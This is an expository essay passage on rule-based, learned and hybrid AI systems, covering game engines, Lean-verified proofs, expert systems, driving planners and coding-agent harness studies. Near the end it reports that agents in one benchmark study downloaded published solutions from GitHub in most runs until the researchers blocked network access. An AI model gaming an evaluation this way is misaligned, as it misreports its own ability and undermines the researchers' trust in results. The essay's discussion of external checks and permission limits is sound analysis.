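After this defeat, Stockfish's developers gave the hand-built engine a small neural network for judging positions but kept its search, including many shortcuts that people had designed. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) calls Stockfish the strongest chess engine, and adds that its network learned from the judgements of an older Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. One of the best designs in chess therefore still contains a good deal of human knowledge.

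MuZero removed the rules from inside the search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn the current position into a list of numbers and to predict how that list would change after an imagined move. The list only has to be useful for predicting good moves, rewards and the eventual winner, so it does not have to describe a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

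Outside the search, a conventional program still supplied MuZero with the legal moves for the actual position, and it ended and scored the games. MuZero's search could include illegal moves, although MuZero soon learned to give them little weight. A learned model like this is good enough for choosing moves but would not support a safety proof, because a shield needs a model that is certain to include everything that can happen.

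Search also helped MuZero less in Atari games than in Go. Its Go play kept improving with more thinking time, but in Atari games the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well with only one. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its learned model was less accurate for Atari games.

### Chess networks that do not search

Later networks play chess well without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million human games. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

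This network does not search, but it learned from Stockfish's searches, which scored every legal move in every training position and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a stronger network that uses far less computation per move. It also learned from search, through games that a searching program had played against itself. It sometimes evaluates a position better than a search does. In one case it estimated a 76% chance of a draw, while Stockfish still rated one side as winning easily after examining 11 billion positions.

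Adding search to a good network still makes it much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. At that difference, the network alone would score about 4% against the version with search.

Learned play is also less dependable in unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a network that always chose legal moves in ordinary positions. Its moves were legal in 96.45% of the shuffled starting positions of a variant called Chess960, and in 90.2% of positions crowded with extra knights and rooks. These rates are high for positions unlike any in its training data, but a few lines of conventional code would make every move legal.

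### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

In mathematics, the symbolic part of a hybrid can both search for proofs and check them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a proof assistant that reduces the need for mathematicians to check proofs repeatedly by hand. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

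Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with the methods of AlphaZero. A language model turned about a million written problems into formal statements for practice. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and learned from those that Lean accepted. In AlphaGeometry 2, a symbolic program derived everything that followed from a diagram. When it got stuck, a language model suggested adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line.

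AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points and reaching the gold-medal standard. They read the questions in ordinary language, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit. This is strong evidence that a model does not need a formal language to find proofs at that level. It is weaker evidence that formal methods were a handicap, because the problems were different and language models had improved greatly in a year. Aristotle, a system from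 the company Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. The main practical difference was that people had to read and grade the ordinary proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Checking mattered much more in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

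The communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

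Only the first ground depended on human judgement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. The same limit applies to a shield's safety rule. The Riemann hypothesis, however, takes only a few lines to state, and experts had studied them carefully.

Claude, the learned system, wrote the proof, and Lean's kernel, the symbolic checker, verified it. The kernel could not have produced the proof itself, but without its check nobody could have trusted 17 million lines from a language model so soon. The work also relied on human knowledge. Claude had learned from human writing, Alpöge guided it for months, and the proof builds on Mathlib, which people had spent years writing. Torres also cites a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

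Mathematicians could also be certain of the proof before they understood it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers human readers a 265-page draft guide, which still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. The Lean file is a complete and faithful record of why the theorem is true, but like a very long rule trace, it is of little use to someone who wants to know the main idea.

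### What games and mathematics have in common

Games and mathematics both have exact rules. A Go program can calculate the position after any move without error, and a proof checker can always determine whether a step is allowed. Checking an answer also takes less work than finding one. Confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions.

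Practice is almost unlimited as well. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. A mail robot making twenty trips a day would need about 670 years to make that many trips. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, and a robot in an office building has no equivalent.

Most agents lack at least one of these advantages. Schrittwieser and colleagues name robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where planners cannot simply be given the rules of the environment. A customer-service agent can practise on simulated customers, but no program can say for certain whether a real one was satisfied. A medical agent may wait years to learn whether its advice was right. Programming agents come closer to having these advantages because a computer can test their code in seconds, although code can pass its tests and still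 be wrong.

### Arguing from famous successes

People remember these programs because they won, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 teams try to replace hand-built knowledge with learning, and 10 succeed. If nine of the successes become famous but only two of the 90 failures do, a reader who knows only those 11 attempts will conclude that learning succeeds 82% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

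There were many less famous attempts in the same games. In their AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, a 1990s program that learned to evaluate positions and won only 13% of its games against a conventional opponent. In their AlphaGo Zero paper, they describe two programs that learned Go by self-play and reached only a weak amateur level. For decades, hand-written chess programs got better results than learned ones.

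Supporters of the bitter lesson can reply that it predicts this pattern, with learning losing until computers are fast enough. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any failure of learning can be blamed on computers that are still too slow. A fairer test would choose a range of tasks in advance, including some with no simulator, and compare the best hand-built, hybrid and learned agents on all of them at a fixed date.

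Defenders of hybrids are also selective in their examples. Marcus can point to the search in AlphaGo or to Lean's role in the Riemann proof, but neither resembles a set of production rules that recommend actions, because AlphaGo's search formula contains no advice about Go and Lean's kernel contains none about prime numbers.

### Which part of the hybrid survived

The knowledge DeepMind removed from its Go programs was mostly advice about how to play, in the form of human games, hand-designed features and rules of thumb. DeepMind kept a general procedure for looking ahead and an exact test of which moves were legal and who had won. The symbolic part that remained essential in the Riemann proof was also an exact test, which checked whether each step was valid.

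If a mail robot developed the way the Go programs did, its designers would first remove its hand-written preferences among corridors. They would keep its planner longer, along with its ban on stairwells, which, like a rule of chess, limits what the robot may do without recommending a route.

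## What deployed agents use

Companies suffer the consequences when the agents they deploy fail, so their design choices are some evidence of which designs work. But a company seldom builds the same product both with and without rules, so a working system can show that its design was good enough for the job without showing that another would have done worse.

### Simulated pilots and computer orders

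In October 1997, the American armed forces held a 48-hour training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War, in which a Soar program named TacAir-Soar flew all the simulated U.S. fixed-wing aircraft. Randolph Jones, John Laird and colleagues described the program in 1999. It had about 5,200 rules and flew 722 sorties in the exercise. Its simulated pilots could carry out most of the missions real crews fly, coordinate with people by radio and accept new orders in flight.

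Rules suited this job unusually well. Air forces already write down how their pilots should fly a mission, and a training exercise needs pilots who behave that way. The simulator also gave the program data about other aircraft directly, so it didn't have to recognise them in images. The exercise included no competing learned system. Soar had no numeric preferences until 2003, so the simulated pilots chose among operators by symbolic preferences alone. Soar's best-known deployment therefore provides evidence for rules but doesn't support learned values or hybrids.

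XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, is a better guide to how much work it takes to maintain a large set of rules. It checked that the parts in customers' computer orders would work together and added missing ones such as cables. Digital credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. But in 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly hard to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language that gave the rules more structure.

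XCON's rules needed so much upkeep largely because they described a catalogue of parts, and Digital kept bringing out new ones. A learned system would have needed new examples for each part too, although collecting them might have been less work than rewriting 3,100 rules a year. A rule against entering stairwells doesn't need this kind of revision, because stairwells stay dangerous. The upkeep of a rule probably depends more on how fast the facts behind it change than on the total number of rules.

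### Learned driving and rule-based checks

Neural networks became standard for perception in self-driving cars years ago, because nobody could write adequate rules for recognising a cyclist in a camera image. The dispute in self-driving is about planning (choosing a path and a speed).

In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues won the planning challenge of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Their rule-based planner followed the centre of the lane. At each moment it combined five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulated the 15 resulting paths a few seconds ahead, and took the one that scored best for safety, progress and comfort. It scored above 90 out of 100 when it controlled the simulated car, well ahead of the learned planners in the comparison. It did badly on a different test, predicting the exact path the human driver had taken. The winning entry added a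 network that adjusted only the later part of each path. This fixed the low prediction score and left the driving score unchanged, because the car always made a new plan before reaching that part.

The test conditions somewhat favoured the rule-based planner. Its scoring closely resembled the benchmark's, and in one version of the test the other cars also followed a simple formula for keeping their distance. In 2024 Jie Cheng and colleagues reported that a learned planner, PLUTO, outperformed the rule-based one, though PLUTO's best version still used rules to simulate and score the paths the network suggested.

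Companies differ on how much to rely on hand-written rules. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. In 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, defended the choice by arguing that some driving trade-offs are hard to write down as rules. For example, whether to drive through a large puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane depends on how far the driver can see and whether anyone is coming.

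Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also puts large learned models at the centre of its system. The company said in December 2025 that these models produce explicit descriptions of objects and the road, and that a separate layer on board validates the planned path. In January 2026, Nvidia described a similar arrangement for a Mercedes-Benz car, in which a learned system does the driving while a conventional one runs in parallel as a safeguard. None of these three companies still relies on hand-written rules for most of the driving, and two keep a separate check on it.

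Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published the most exact rules for such a check. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, from 2017, sets the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. The rule allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

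Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ at half a second, a at 2, b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the designers assume that the car behind will brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. The formula's guarantee holds only if both cars brake as assumed and, like a shield's, depends on the accuracy of its model of the world and of the sensors that measure the distance. A learned planner can propose any action that passes the check.

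Accident records don't settle which arrangement is safer. Waymo estimates that over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This is good evidence that the whole system is safe where it operates, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the validation layer, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and staff who can give them guidance remotely. Most Teslas drive with cameras alone, almost anywhere, under a human driver who is supposed to intervene and who prevents some crashes and probably causes others.

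The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but the reports do not include how far the cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. A count of how often the rules overrode the learned planner, with simulations of what would have happened otherwise, would be more useful. Comparing the actual and simulated outcomes would hold the car, sensors and streets constant.

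### Cognitive architectures inside language-model agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* argues that language-model agents and Soar have a common form. A production rule originally specified that one string of symbols could be rewritten as another. A language model similarly turns a prompt X into X followed by Y, except that it assigns a probability to every possible Y. The program that decides what goes into the prompt and what happens to the output serves the same function as Soar's decision cycle.

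The same paper gives two reasons why cognitive architectures lost popularity. These architectures work only where somebody can describe the situation in logical statements, and they need many rules in advance. A language model eases both problems, since it accepts any text and has learned its "rules" from the internet, but it lacks rules that people can read and rely on.

To check how much of the older designs has reappeared, Fan and Lan compared ten historical architectures with eight general frameworks for language agents and 42 specialised systems, grading each match from 0 to 4. A grade of 0 means the two share only a label, such as "reflection". A 3 means a definite event triggers the mechanism automatically, and a 4 means experience also changes how the agent uses it later. For nine of the ten architectures, at least one modern system reached grade 3 or 4 on a central mechanism. The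 general frameworks mostly provide ways to store information, call tools, and pause and resume, and leave others to decide what should trigger what.

Most of what deployed agents lack is connections between mechanisms. In ACT-R, if recalling a fact takes two seconds, the rules that fire before the recall get two points less reward, so the agent can learn to avoid a method that depends on facts it seldom uses. Several modern systems learn which notes to keep or look up, but Fan and Lan found none that combines the ease of recall, the delay and the value of the resulting action in one calculation.

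Modern systems also reproduce only parts of Soar's treatment of impasses. One classifies failed tool calls and looks up a remedy, another lets an agent try a repair in a separate copy of its work, and others change their later behaviour after a failure. No system in the review combines all three with chunking, which gives each new rule exact conditions for when it applies. A lesson saved as an English sentence, such as "check the file path first", has no such conditions, so the agent may apply it where it does harm.

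These grades are provisional because one person assigned them and because gaps may close quickly. Fan and Lan began with six missing combinations and dropped one when they found that GraSP already had it. They do not claim that the other five would improve performance. Engineers may have left out ACT-R's coupling because a computer can search a million notes in a moment and so has less need to limit recall. Engineers also seem to have arrived at many of the matching solutions independently, which is mild evidence that the solutions are useful but not that anyone needs the original architectures.

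### The same model in different harnesses

Programming agents contain a lot of conventional code. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven and found the same seven subsystems in all of them. Marcus is therefore right that Claude Code combines a neural network with explicit program logic. He also makes the stronger claim that the advance came from that logic and not from scale. This can be tested, because if he is right, the same model should do much worse in a harness with little logic.

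Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran this test with seven models and three harnesses. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the conversation. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with 7,000 for OpenCode, an open-source product, and 16,600 for Claude Code. The table shows how many of 45 difficult programming tasks four of the models solved, with repeated runs listed separately.

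| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, its own company's elaborate harness, than in the minimal one. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and Han also found that removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line or using a release from a year earlier changed the score of an older model, Claude Opus 5, by at most one task of the 45.

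The repeated runs are the most valuable part of the design. When Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, a median of 13% of hard tasks changed from pass to fail or back. The median was also 13% when they changed the harness, and 26% when they changed the model. On 45 tasks, 13% is about six. Even if all six favoured the same harness, chance would produce such a split 3% of the time. Many published gains come from running each harness once on a few dozen tasks, which is hardly enough to distinguish a better harness from a lucky one.

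This is strong evidence against the claim that Claude Code's explicit logic accounts for most of its success on short programming tasks. It doesn't show that a model can do without any harness, because mini-SWE-agent still has a loop, a tool and a step limit. It also doesn't measure what a harness may have contributed during training. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep learning to do what the harness did for them, and that engineers then delete the code that has become unnecessary. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) provides some support for this. It cites experiments that trained one model by reinforcement learning inside various harnesses, with gains from 0.6 to 22.6 points depending on the harness. Conventional code may therefore have helped to produce abilities that no longer depend on it.

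### Are elaborate harnesses outgrown?

The bitter lesson suggests that hand-written structure will start to hold good models back. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Freehand* that this has already happened. Their harness gives the model a command line, control of its own memory and a meter of its usage. The instructions are about 200 words long and prescribe no workflow. The model sets its own time limits for commands and decides what to drop from its conversation when space runs short.

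Freehand scored higher than the harnesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply for their own models in all 11 combinations of model and task type, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, however, the companies' own harnesses did better. Freehand also beat a harness that offers only a command line but fixes the workflow and time limits, which suggests that decisions about workflow and time limits made a difference, not just the number of tools.

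An average difference of five points is about the smallest that Liu and Han's larger task set could reliably detect, and the people who tested Freehand also built it. Still, if each comparison were a coin toss, all 11 would go the same way about once in 1,000 tries. The comparisons are not fully independent because they share models and tasks, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

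Other comparisons also suggest that strong models need less help, though the evidence is weaker. Ramp, a software company, tested models in their developers' harnesses and in a plain harness with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plots the points that 13 models lost in the plain harness against a general index of ability. Abler models tended to lose less (p = 0.051). Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 points, while GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the six models the post lists individually, lost 9.8. But GPT-6.1 Terra also lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8, although their index scores were nearly the same, at 42 and 41. Ability explained about 30% of the variation, so most of it came from other factors, such as how each company trained its models.

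Weak models do not always benefit from more structure either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The study tested four models, and with each of them, none of the three richer harnesses completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. The richer harnesses most hurt GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the weaker models. Its completion rate was 29 points lower in one of them, and it broke working code more often in all three. Qwen3.6, the weakest model in Liu and Han's table, also did at least as well with the minimal harness on the hard tasks.

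A harness adapted to the task helps weak models more clearly. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports that on a chemistry task, an automatically improved harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 33% with mini-SWE-agent to 58%, and Qwen3.6 from 16% to 48%. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which tested agents on software security, found that such gains do not transfer reliably between models. A harness built for one model raised a second model's score by 24.5 points because it contained repair procedures that model lacked, but lowered a third's by 12.2.

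Giving other models the leading model's harness does not bring them up to its level. In *RIFT* (2026), where agents write code to reconstruct simulated worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.12 in Claude Code, while three other models in the same harness scored between 17.97 and 43.82. Structure may still help a strong model on long projects. The engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran writes in Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) that his team's harness work had lifted Claude well above its baseline. This is a developer's account of its own product, written in March 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

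Harnesses differ much more consistently in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps where Claude Code took 104 and sent a growing conversation back to the model at each step. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, while success rates were no more than eight points apart.

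### Supplying skill, checking results and limiting permissions

Each side might be right about a different part of the harness. Instructions on how to debug a program make up for something the model does poorly, so a better model should make them unnecessary. The need for a rule that the agent may not touch the customer database doesn't depend on how well the agent programs. If this distinction holds, the bitter lesson applies to the debugging instructions but not to the database rule.

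The evidence supports the half about skill reasonably well. The Freehand results and Ramp's data both fit it, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports from practice that detailed instructions and retrieval tricks tended to become unnecessary with stronger models. One mathematical system removed several that its predecessor had needed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic describes the same change at the company Browser Use, which first wrote thousands of lines of code to find and click things on a web page, and later let the model control the browser directly and write any helper code it lacked.

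Memory management does not fit neatly into either category. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent's conversation to 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old results and intervened whenever the agent stalled, the agent fully solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43. A model with more room would gain less, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that any task longer than the model's context window needs some harness. Freehand keeps this function too, but lets the model decide what to cut, whereas other harnesses follow a fixed rule.

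Checks on results can be partly replaced. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) divides a harness into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which give it feedback afterwards. Naresh Jain tried a harness with both in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026). Agents had to build a web service that handled orders and responded correctly to several kinds of failure. The guides were formal specifications with examples, and the sensors were automatic tests against those specifications. A separate program then ran 178 more tests that the agents never saw.

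*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) summarises results in which GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten attempts with the harness and all ten without it. The harness raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68. With the harness, a cheaper model went from three successes in ten attempts to ten, and each success cost less than one attempt by GPT-6 Sol alone. The stronger model needed neither the harness's checks nor its guidance in these attempts, but the sample is small. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten attempts about one time in 18.

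Without the 178 outer tests, Jain could not have discovered that GPT-6 Sol did not need the inner checks. Every comparison of harnesses described here likewise relied on something outside the agent to determine whether the work was correct. Once an agent stops making a mistake, a company can drop the check that helped the agent correct it, but it has less reason to drop the final check, which would show whether the mistake had come back.

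These experiments offer almost no direct evidence about permissions because they count solved tasks. A rule that blocks one improper refund in 10,000 requests would usually have nothing to block in a run of 445 tasks, so the harness without it would score just as well and cost slightly less. The best measurements are still from Hong and colleagues, whose checks on tool calls did not reduce success.

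Liu and Han ran into the problem by accident. In their early experiments the agents had internet access, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published solution from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked network access from outside the agent. A more capable model could have found the solution at least as easily, so they would still have needed the block. A model with better judgement about what the researchers wanted might not have needed it, but they would have had to confirm that judgement before removing the block.

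Even people who want to strip harnesses down tend to keep this part. Zunic's principle is to give the model as many actions as he can and "then restrict". Applying it takes care, because the same line of code can serve different purposes. A time limit on each command may be a guess about how long a good programmer would wait, and Freehand's results suggest leaving that to a strong model. Or it may keep a runaway program from spending the company's money, in which case the model's programming skill does not matter. Anyone simplifying a harness therefore has to know why each limit is there, but the code often does not record the reason, as with MYCIN's rules.
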